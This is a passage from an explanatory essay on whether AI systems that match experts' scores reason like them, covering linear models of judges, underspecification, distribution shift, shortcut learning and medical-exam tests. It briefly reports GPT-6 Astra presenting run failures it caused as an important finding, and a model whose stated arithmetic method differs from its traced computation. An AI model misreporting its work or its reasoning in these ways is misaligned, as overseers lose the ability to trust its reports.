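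That lost knowledge may be necessary for judging unusual cases. The equation can't show whether it is, because C is an average over all cases. Some of that knowledge could be about everyday patterns. A fact like Professor Glotz's broken leg is so rare that it would add very little to C, even if the expert always used it correctly.

Experts seem to have more of this knowledge than novices. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. The gap may be exaggerated, because many experiments didn't report C and the review counted it as zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that modelling improved novices' accuracy by 0.12 and experts' by only 0.03. This is consistent with experts having more of this knowledge, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference.

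Averaging several experts' ratings reduces inconsistency without losing as much of their knowledge. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 judges, the accuracy of the average was 0.35, better than the typical judge or the typical model. A weighted sum fitted to this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging cancels the judges' separate lapses but keeps any valid patterns they share, so the weighted sum had less noise left to remove and could lose more of the judges' knowledge. The drawback of averaging is that every judge has to rate every case.

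### Almost any weights will do

Goldberg's explanation was that a model keeps an expert's strategy and removes the random error. Dawes pointed out that, if the strategy is what matters, weights taken from experts should work better than random weights. He and his colleague Corrigan tested this on five data sets. They chose weights at random 10,000 times for each set, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlations with the true values.

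| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

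Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights overall, and equal weights did better in all five. This fits Grove and Meehl's argument that exact weights matter little. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, even though they give the greater weight to different cues. The correlation is higher when the cues tend to rise and fall together.

This makes it even harder to infer an expert's reasoning from a model that closely reproduces the expert's answers. A close fit is weak evidence that the expert adds up cues, and it may also be weak evidence about which cues the expert relies on most. Dawes concluded that the experts' contribution was knowing which cues to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. In these studies, people had already made those choices before anyone fitted a model.

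### AI that learns from experts

Some AI systems, such as a network that learns to reproduce radiologists' reports, are paramorphic models on a much larger scale. The New York mammogram network is not a paramorphic model, because it learned from biopsy results rather than radiologists' opinions. Language models are partly paramorphic, since their training data includes experts' opinions.

Centaur is a recent example of a system built to imitate people in general. Its developers took a language model and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than models designed for each task. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that it is a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a theory of human memory should rule some things out, such as memories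 that grow easier to recall as time passes. Centaur, however, could learn to reproduce that pattern as readily as the real one, in which recall grows harder.

This objection shows that good predictions can't establish that Centaur works as people do, but it doesn't show that Centaur works differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports evidence of a difference, using a task that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was last rewarded. It reports that Centaur reproduces the human mix of these strategies but doesn't arrive at them within the limits that theories of human learning set for people.

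Goldberg's result also holds for AI. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the records. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this effect with a small language model and simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts got more than 80% right, but only when it always gave its most probable answer. When it picked answers at random in proportion to their probability, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

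The simulated experts made independent mistakes, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. Real experts often share mistakes, and imitation preserves them. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about a cue, a model of them will reproduce it. The experiment also tested the model on facts that the experts had written about, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar questions. But Abreu and colleagues describe how a model might answer a question that none of its teachers could, by combining a fact from one expert with a related fact from another.

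A weighted sum can't represent a pattern such as "this score matters only if that one is high", however many examples a researcher collects. A neural network can, so it may keep much of the knowledge that Goldberg's weighted-sum models lost. But it needs enough examples to learn each pattern, and rare cases supply few. It also can't learn from a fact that the expert saw but nobody recorded. A network could therefore reproduce an expert's subtle handling of common cases and still miss a rare fact, such as a broken leg, that should change the answer.

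Dawes showed that a linear model can predict well even with imprecise weights if experts choose its cues. That result doesn't apply to a neural network, because the network finds its own cues, and some of them may have nothing to do with the expert's reasons.

Unlike a weighted sum, a language model can also learn experts' explanations, but those explanations may not describe how the experts reach their answers. Psychologist D explained his ratings in detail, yet his explanation predicted them slightly less well than simple addition did. A language model could likewise learn to give an expert's explanation while reaching its answers in some other way. Checking for this requires evidence from inside the system or tests that change the cues.

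## When do two processes that agree on familiar cases come apart?

A change in a cue that only one of two judges uses can break the match between them while barely moving the overall score.

### Two hospitals

Suppose half the patients scanned at hospital A have a certain lung disease. An expert checks each scan for a shadow, which appears in 85% of the ill patients and 15% of the healthy ones. The expert calls everyone with a shadow ill and the rest healthy, and is right 85% of the time.

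The hospital has a portable scanner and a fixed one. Staff use the portable scanner for 85% of the ill patients, many of whom can't leave their beds, and for 15% of the healthy ones. A model has learned to recognise images from the portable scanner, and it calls everyone scanned on that machine ill. It is also right 85% of the time.

Hospital B has the same two scanners but assigns patients to them at random. The shadow is as good a sign as before, so the expert still gets 85% right. The scanner now has no relation to the disease, so the model gets 50%, which is chance. At a hospital that sent most of its ill patients to the fixed scanner, the model would do worse than chance. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports this effect in tests on clinical data, where models that relied completely on a misleading cue fell below chance when the researchers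 reversed it.

Now suppose that 98% of the model's cases come from hospital A and 2% from hospital B. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 85% + 0.02 × 50% = 84.3%.

The loss is 0.7 points. In a test on 1,000 cases, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or 1.1 points, so the loss is too small to detect. The test would need about 10,000 cases for the loss to equal two standard errors.

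Sorting the same 1,000 results by hospital would reveal a large gap. About 20 of the cases would come from hospital B, and the model would get about 10 of them right instead of the expected 17, a difference of about three standard errors for a group of 20. But nobody would think to sort the cases this way without suspecting that the hospital mattered.

A change can also make the expert fail rather than the model. Suppose every patient at hospital A starts taking a drug that clears the shadow without curing the disease, while staff keep using the scanners as before. An expert who doesn't know about the drug's effect will call everyone healthy and be right half the time. The model will still be right 85% of the time, because its cue has nothing to do with lungs and the drug doesn't affect it.

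### How far apart can they get?

There is a limit to how much two systems can disagree after a shift, and it follows from how often they disagreed before. Sort the cases into kinds, so that each system gives the same answer to every case of one kind. Let P(k) be the share of familiar cases that are of kind k, and let Q(k) be that kind's share after the shift. Let d(k) be 1 if the two systems disagree on kind k and 0 if they agree. Their disagreement on familiar cases is then

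ε = sum of d(k)P(k).

Suppose that the shift makes no familiar kind of case more than w times as common, so that Q(k) is at most wP(k). Suppose also that cases of wholly new kinds make up a share n of the total. Among the familiar kinds, the disagreement after the shift is the sum of d(k)Q(k), which is at most w times the sum of d(k)P(k), or wε. Among the new kinds, past agreement guarantees nothing, and the systems might disagree on every case. So

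disagreement after the shift ≤ wε + n.

Suppose two systems disagree on 1% of familiar cases. If the mix of cases then changes so that no familiar kind becomes more than five times as common and 2% of cases are wholly new, the systems will disagree on at most 7% of cases, with up to 5% from familiar kinds and 2% from new ones. Their accuracies will also differ by at most seven percentage points, because one system can be right where the other is wrong only if they disagree.

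The two-hospital example has four kinds of case, since a scan either has a shadow or doesn't and comes from one scanner or the other. If the two cues are wrong independently of each other, the expert and the model disagree on 25.5% of cases at hospital A and 50% at hospital B. All four kinds occur at both hospitals, but the kinds on which they disagree are 1.96 times as common at hospital B. Since 1.96 × 25.5% is 50%, the disagreement is as large as the bound allows.

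The bound is useful only when ε is small, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that. The Danish AI system and the radiologists were about equally sensitive but disagreed on 23% of cancers. If some of the cancers they disagreed on became twice as common, the bound would allow disagreement on 46%. Even perfect agreement in a test leaves some doubt, because two systems that disagree on 0.3% of cases have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 1,000 cases in a sample. If a shift made the kinds of case they disagree on 100 times as common, they could disagree on 30%.

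In practice, people rarely know w or n in advance. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the worst case directly from the new data. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, describe a method by Rosenfeld and Garg that needs new cases but not their correct answers. It trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the first on old cases while disagreeing with it as much as possible on new ones. If training can produce a critic that does both, then a good score on the old cases is compatible with a bad one on the new cases. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, the estimate is

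error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + (critic's disagreement on new cases − critic's disagreement on old cases).

This estimate holds if the true answers differ from the model's no more harmfully than the critic's answers do. Mishra and Liu found that the method is often too pessimistic, because some new cases closely resemble old ones and the critic has to both agree and disagree with the model on them. They train another program to tell old cases from new and give less weight to the critic's disagreement where it can't tell them apart. On several real datasets, this gave tighter estimates that were still reliable.

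Their correction assumes that the model's error rate on the overlapping cases has not risen. That is sensible when only the mix of cases has changed, but it is false for the two hospitals. Every combination of shadow and scanner at hospital B also occurs at hospital A, yet the model's error rate rises from 15% at A to 50% at B because the relation between the scanner and the disease has changed.

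### Many models with the same score

At hospital A, no test of accuracy could have shown that the shadow was the better cue. A model that used both cues would get 85% right, the same as a model that used either cue alone. All three models give the same answer when the cues agree, and when the cues conflict, the patient is as likely to be ill as healthy, so following either cue is equally accurate.

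This is the problem of underspecification, which also arose with Hoffman's two formulas. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish it from a more familiar problem, in which the misleading cue is the best predictor in the training data. If the scanner had matched the disease 90% of the time at hospital A, training for accuracy would have favoured relying on it, and every well-trained model would have had the same fault. With underspecification, a sound model and an unsound one score equally well, and which one training produces may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start it.

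D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting numbers. The 50 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

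The models also disagreed more when the same types of object appeared in unusual settings. On average, two models gave different answers to 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of the unusual ones. Some of this increase reflects more mistakes, since average accuracy on the unusual photographs was only 25.9% and two wrong answers can differ. A larger model, first trained on about 300 million other images, did better on both sets, but disagreement between its retrained versions still rose from 9.4% on ordinary photographs to 25.3% on unusual ones.

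The team's medical experiment is closer to the example of the two hospitals. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Accuracy varied more from model to model on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. There were only 287 of these images, but the researchers found that the small sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation. When they compared two of the models closely, the probabilities the two gave were about equally reliable for each of the four familiar camera types, but not for the new one.

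Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a standard model of epidemics in which β is the rate at which infected people infect others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.7 with D = 2 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.2. The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak, about 5% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 30% in the second. More early case counts wouldn't help much in telling the versions apart, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would.

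### A tie between current AI models

The image classifiers of 2020 were much weaker than current systems, but similar scores can still hide differences. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into an index. It also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that graders use the same list of requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

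In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on these tasks, both scoring 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the successors to these two. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index. So a leading score on the index doesn't show that a model can do the work unaided.

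An index can hide differences even among the benchmarks it combines. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separates the October pair's results by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

Epoch's comparison differs from D'Amour's experiment because two companies built the models in different ways. Moving from benchmarks to office work also changes both the task and the mix of cases. GPT-6 Astra made one mistake of a kind that a benchmark with clear-cut questions can miss. While running a pilot experiment, it set the limit on other models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

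### Does coping with change require knowing causes?

An expert who understood how the disease, the shadow and the scanners were related could cope with both hospital B and the drug. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any system that makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model is a map of which variables affect which, together with the probabilities involved, and it can be used to predict what will happen when someone intervenes, for example by giving every patient a drug.

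The first theorem covers a system that chooses the best possible decision under every mixture of "local interventions", meaning changes to one variable that don't depend on the values of the others. From this system's decisions alone, one can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect how well the decisions turn out. The second theorem extends this to imperfect systems. If a system's results fall short of the best possible by no more than a small amount, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model, with errors roughly proportional to that amount. The third theorem shows the reverse, that anyone with an accurate enough causal model can use it to find good decisions under these interventions.

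The proof works by finding the points at which the system changes its mind. Imagine a doctor who treats a patient whenever the chance of illness is above 50%. We tell the doctor that a share p of the patients come from a group in which everyone is ill, while the rest are ordinary patients, and we slowly raise p. If the doctor starts treating when p reaches 37.5%, then the rate of illness r among ordinary patients must satisfy

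0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5,

which gives r = 20%. Next, we say that all the ordinary patients have had a vaccine. If the doctor now switches at about 44%, r has fallen to 10%. The doctor's choices therefore contain the information that the vaccine prevents half the cases, even if the doctor never says so. Richens and Everitt's proof extends this approach to every relevant variable, including ones that the system can't observe.

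The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't change the facts that determine whether it was a good one. A diagnosis usually meets this condition, but a treatment doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that the results can be extended to decisions that do have such effects.
- The best decision depends on the circumstances. A system that should always give the same answer needs no knowledge.
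- The system copes with changes to every relevant variable. If it copes with fewer, its decisions may reveal only part of the causal model.
- The task isn't one of the rare, finely balanced ones in which a variable has an effect that never alters the best decision.

The theorems also don't cover shifts that are hard to describe as interventions, such as a change in how a clinic selects its patients or the appearance of a new variable.

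A system needs much less to stay accurate under one particular shift. A program that checks only for the shadow will keep its 85% accuracy at hospital B, though it has no information about what causes the shadow. The same program would fail when patients take the drug. To do well in both situations, a system would need information that the drug acts on the shadow rather than on the disease, and that the scanner is informative only where staff choose it according to how ill the patient is. So if an AI system matches experts at a second hospital, we can't conclude that it has learned how the disease works.

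More data from the first hospital may not provide this knowledge either. Without further assumptions, records of a disease and a symptom generally can't show which causes the other. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting a model to a new setting can therefore involve a hidden problem of working out what causes what.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't learn by making random decisions about these patients and watching what happens. To do well from the first day, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. Any AI system that did equally well across a wide range of such moves would need similar knowledge. It might still reason differently from the doctor, because the theorems concern what information its decisions contain, not how it computes them.

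### Answering one case at a time

A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason to expect that many matched systems have no such knowledge. It studies systems that act in an environment to reach goals, and proves that a system concerned only with the next step can be optimal without a model of its world. Nobody can work out from such a system's choices, even roughly, how likely each action is to lead to each result. Intuitively, the system has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

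This changes when goals require several steps. Suppose a system can reach goals made up of as many as n steps, and its success rate is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, one can recover P from the system's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points when n is 11 and 7.5 when n is 101. A system that reliably carries out long plans must therefore have an accurate model of its world, whatever its design.

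Most comparisons between AI systems and experts test only one step per case: the system gets a scan or a file and gives an answer. Matching an expert on that step is weaker evidence of understanding than matching an expert at managing a patient's treatment over months would be.

The 2025 results assume that the system can observe everything relevant and that the environment's rules never change, so they apply only to new goals in a fixed world. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Their result about the next step doesn't conflict with the 2024 theorems, because a system that gives one answer at a time can be perfect without a model while conditions stay the same, but needs a causal model to remain nearly perfect through many kinds of change.

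### Accuracy on the line

A model's accuracy on familiar cases is often a good guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. When they plotted the two on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the models usually fell close to a straight line, so those that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data, by a predictable amount.

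The table gives some of their results. R² measures how closely the models follow the line, with 1 meaning perfectly.

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A new set of small photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| A new version of the ImageNet test photographs | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs from new camera locations, with models that had first learned from ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
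| The same animal photographs, with models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

This is evidence against worrying too much about process. Neural networks work very differently from much older methods, such as one that labels a picture by finding the most similar pictures in its training data, yet for the small photographs both kinds of model fell on the same line. Changing the models' size, the length of training or the amount of data moved them along the line but not away from it. The pattern seems to hold for language models too. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) assumes that language models with better scores on familiar data will tend to do better on other data, and removes that effect before comparing results on different shifted test sets.

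This finding is compatible with D'Amour's. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, and across such a range, models that score higher on familiar cases usually also score higher on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal scores on familiar cases, so those scores couldn't predict how the models would differ on unfamiliar ones. The same is true when an AI system matches an expert.

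The line is also hard to apply to experts. A radiologist, for example, hasn't learned from the training data that most models on a line share, and nobody has shown that people fall on the same line as the models. Even a perfect line would predict only the AI system's accuracy on the new cases, which is often well below its accuracy on the old ones. The system would keep matching the expert only if the expert's accuracy fell by about as much, which has to be measured separately.

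### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found the best-known exception in models that look for tumour tissue in slides of breast cancer samples. They tested the models on slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently, and apparently some models depended on those differences much more than others. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Training on artificially altered copies of the slides reduced it considerably but didn't eliminate it.

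Misleading cues explain several of the other exceptions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour gave a hint about the digit. When some training labels were also wrong, the usual relation reversed, so that models with better scores on familiar data did worse after the colour became less informative. The usual relation returned when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. The same misleading cue can therefore be fairly harmless or very harmful, depending on how accurate the labels are and how long training lasts.

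*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that misleading cues can bend the line into a moon shape. The paper also tested a popular shortcut that uses how often two models agree to predict their accuracy on new cases without knowing the correct answers. The shortcut worked almost perfectly when there was no misleading cue, but when there was one, the models agreed more often than they were right. In the two-hospital example, two models that both go by the scanner would agree on every patient at hospital B and be right only half the time.

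*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports another exception in a setting much like the two hospitals. It studies "provenance shift", in which data come from several sources and the relation between source and outcome changes. Across five training runs, a model's accuracy on its worst-performing group in familiar data didn't reliably predict the same measure after the shift. The size of the shift predicted it much better. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the result is consistent with the tissue-slide result.

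For someone deciding whether to rely on a match, the type of shift therefore matters more than how well the line holds on average. The line is most reliable when new cases come from nearly the same collection process as the old ones. It is least reliable when a cue that helped in the training data no longer indicates the right answer, which is why the match fails in the two-hospital example.

### When a different process is harmless

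The safest case is two processes that provably give the same answer for every possible input, as Quicksort and Mergesort do. Nobody can prove this about a radiologist and a neural network, so confidence that they will agree on unfamiliar cases has to rest on weaker conditions.

If a system and the experts rarely disagreed on individual test cases, they should rarely disagree on later cases that are nearly the same. A clinic that tests a system on its own patients and then keeps the same scanners, staff and referral rules may come close to meeting this condition for a while. It would need to record disagreements case by case, because two equally accurate processes can make their errors on different cases.

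When conditions change, a different process is still harmless if the change doesn't affect the cues on which the expert and the model differ. Suppose a third hospital has fewer ill patients but uses its scanners just as hospital A does. The expert and the model will both remain 85% accurate, even though the expert relies on the lungs and the model on the scanner. We can only count on this if we know which cues the model uses, and finding out usually takes an experiment like the one with blurred mammograms.

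A system may also cope with changes to its cues if it has learned enough about causes and can tell what has changed. Its causal model can be incomplete as long as it covers the changes the system will meet, but it is hard to know which changes those will be.

A difference in process can be useful while both judges are still reading the same cases. When the model moves to hospital B, its disagreement with the expert doubles from about a quarter of cases to half. Fifty patients would be enough to make that increase hard to miss, even without knowing which patients were ill. If the hospital had replaced the expert with a second model that also relied on the scanner, there would be no disagreement to notice.

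## What do AI systems rely on when they reach expert-level scores?

The model that relied on the scanner instead of the lungs was a made-up example, but researchers have found real systems that did much the same. They have also found systems that get right answers by methods no person would use, and some of those methods work well on new inputs.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. The best-known examples come from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions to train and test neural networks to detect pneumonia. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals they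 were trained on. The networks could also identify which hospital system an image came from almost perfectly, which helped their scores because pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's X-rays than in the others'.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately. They used methods that estimate which parts of an image affect the output, and found that the systems relied on features unrelated to disease. A later paper, *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, lists these features as side markers (the letters that show left and right), annotations and image borders. The COVID-19 systems failed when tested at new hospitals.

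The way researchers had collected the images made shortcuts likely. Positive and negative X-rays often came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even a test at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut, because it may work there too.

Newer imaging models often take text as well as pictures, which gives them more possible shortcuts. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested such models with the mammogram blank, missing or replaced by an unrelated photograph, so that the correct response was "none of the above". When asked for the standard category of cancer suspicion, the general-purpose models InternVL and Qwen chose that response 75% to 100% of the time, while MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, almost never chose it.

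A model that grades a mammogram it hasn't been given must be basing its answer on something else, perhaps the wording of the question or the most common grade. Some of its correct answers could therefore have nothing to do with the image, though this doesn't prove that the model fails to use a real mammogram when it has one.

The wording of the answer options can also help a system answer without looking at the image. A wrong option that contains an absolute term, such as "always", is easy to rule out. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which studies shortcuts in medical questions with images, used GPT-5.4 to rewrite such options without changing the correct answer.

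### Two routes to one sum

Researchers can sometimes trace a process inside the model rather than infer it from failures. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features led to an answer, then suppressed or swapped those features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as expected.

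Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 by two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, and puts it near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model combines the two and answers 95. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so this works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true answer.

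When asked how it got 95, the model's explanation was that it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The tracing found no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but learns to do the sums in a separate process. Hoffman's Psychologist D may have been just as wrong about his own method.

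The model's explanations are sometimes accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. Someone who read only the two explanations would have had trouble telling which was accurate.

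The model uses the same addition method in very different settings. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model predicted the finishing time of an astronomical measurement and when it completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 came out. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's answer changed to 1998.

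It is less clear how well the method would work on long numbers. An estimate of 92 for a true answer of 95 is about 3% too low, which is close enough for the last digit to correct. For a sum of about 5,000, the same percentage error would be 150, which is too large for the last digit to correct. The model would need some other way to get the middle digits right.

This kind of tracing gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

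### Directions without a map

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network that gives good directions must have learned the street layout. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random ones. Both succeeded on 99% of ordinary rides.

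The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, and got a tangle that looked little like Manhattan. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-route network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. A network with a correct map would have succeeded every time. The rate probably fell because a detour puts the taxi somewhere that no shortest route to its destination would go, so the training routes hadn't covered the situation.

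The network trained on random routes did much better, and still succeeded on 74% of rides when three quarters of its turns were replaced at random.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later looked inside these networks and found that the one trained on random routes did have a good map. From its internal activity, the researchers could identify 99.6% of Manhattan's intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also found a "compass" that pointed towards the destination. Both the map and the compass affected the directions. For example, when the researchers turned the compass north or south, the taxi went that way.

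This network's directions implied a tangled map because it sometimes failed to represent the taxi's position clearly. It stores thousands of intersections in a limited space, so their signals overlap. On long rides that were still far from the destination, the signal for the taxi's current position became weak, and the network sometimes output an illegal turn that would have been legal at another intersection. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that had produced the tangled map. Strengthening the position signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

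So the first study's conclusion was too harsh for the random-route network. It holds for the shortest-route network, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. In their hardest detour test, which usually forced the turn the network rated least likely, the shortest-route network failed every time, while the random-route network succeeded on 63% of rides.

Tests on ordinary rides could not have distinguished these two networks, which is another example of underspecification. The random-route network also shows that a system with accurate knowledge of its world can still fail if it can't apply that knowledge in an unusual situation.

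### Exam questions with the answer removed

Language models now score above human experts on some medical exams. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that the best models scored 94.7% on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 87% for experts. The models' scores could reflect medical reasoning, but they could also reflect recognition of familiar questions and answers.

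*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested what models rely on by replacing the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 usable questions. A model that had worked out the correct treatment should select the new option, because that treatment was no longer listed. The models could reason in writing before answering.

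| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. I think this is only partly right. In nearly every exam, one of the listed treatments is correct, so picking the best one available is a sensible habit, and a doctor might do the same. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how many points they would have lost.

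A larger study of Polish medical exams shows how much this habit can affect scores. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made the same kind of substitution, and the score of one small model, MediPhi, rose from 33% to 61% on the Polish-language final exam for medical graduates. The researchers traced this rise to the model's strong tendency to choose "none of the answers is correct" in Polish. On the English version, its score fell from 63% to 20%. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model chooses that option.

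The best model in the Polish study, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 89.0% to 57.0% on the English version. That is a large drop for a 2026 model, but the models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason in writing first. The study also left out the flagship commercial models. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) has the closest result for one of those, a score of 82.7% by GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, a version of MedQA that mixes in altered and unanswerable questions. We can't tell how much the changes lowered its score without its result on the same questions before alteration.

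Nananukul and Kejriwal took away the options altogether. Across 12 models, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses explain only a little of this. If a model knew the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guessed the rest at random, its score would be

k + (1 − k)/4.

For a score of 82.3%, k is 76.4%, so guessing would account for about 6 of the 31 points. Ruling out bad options probably accounts for some of the rest, and that is a real skill but differs from making a diagnosis unprompted. Open questions are also harder for both people and models, and some exam questions make little sense without their options.

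The same study tested for memorised questions by showing models only the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of questions. Yet with the options shown, models were only 7.4 points less accurate on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, and those made up most of their correct answers. Memorisation therefore seems to explain a small part of the scores. (It could be more than the gap suggests, since a model may remember a question's answer without being able to reconstruct its wording.)

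### Addition on a clock face

A process can be much stranger than any of these and still be reliable. In clock arithmetic, also called modular addition, counting starts again after a fixed number, so 8 + 7 is 3 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on such sums and worked out the full method the models had learned, which turns addition into rotation around a circle.

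Using the steps set out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock would go like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°.
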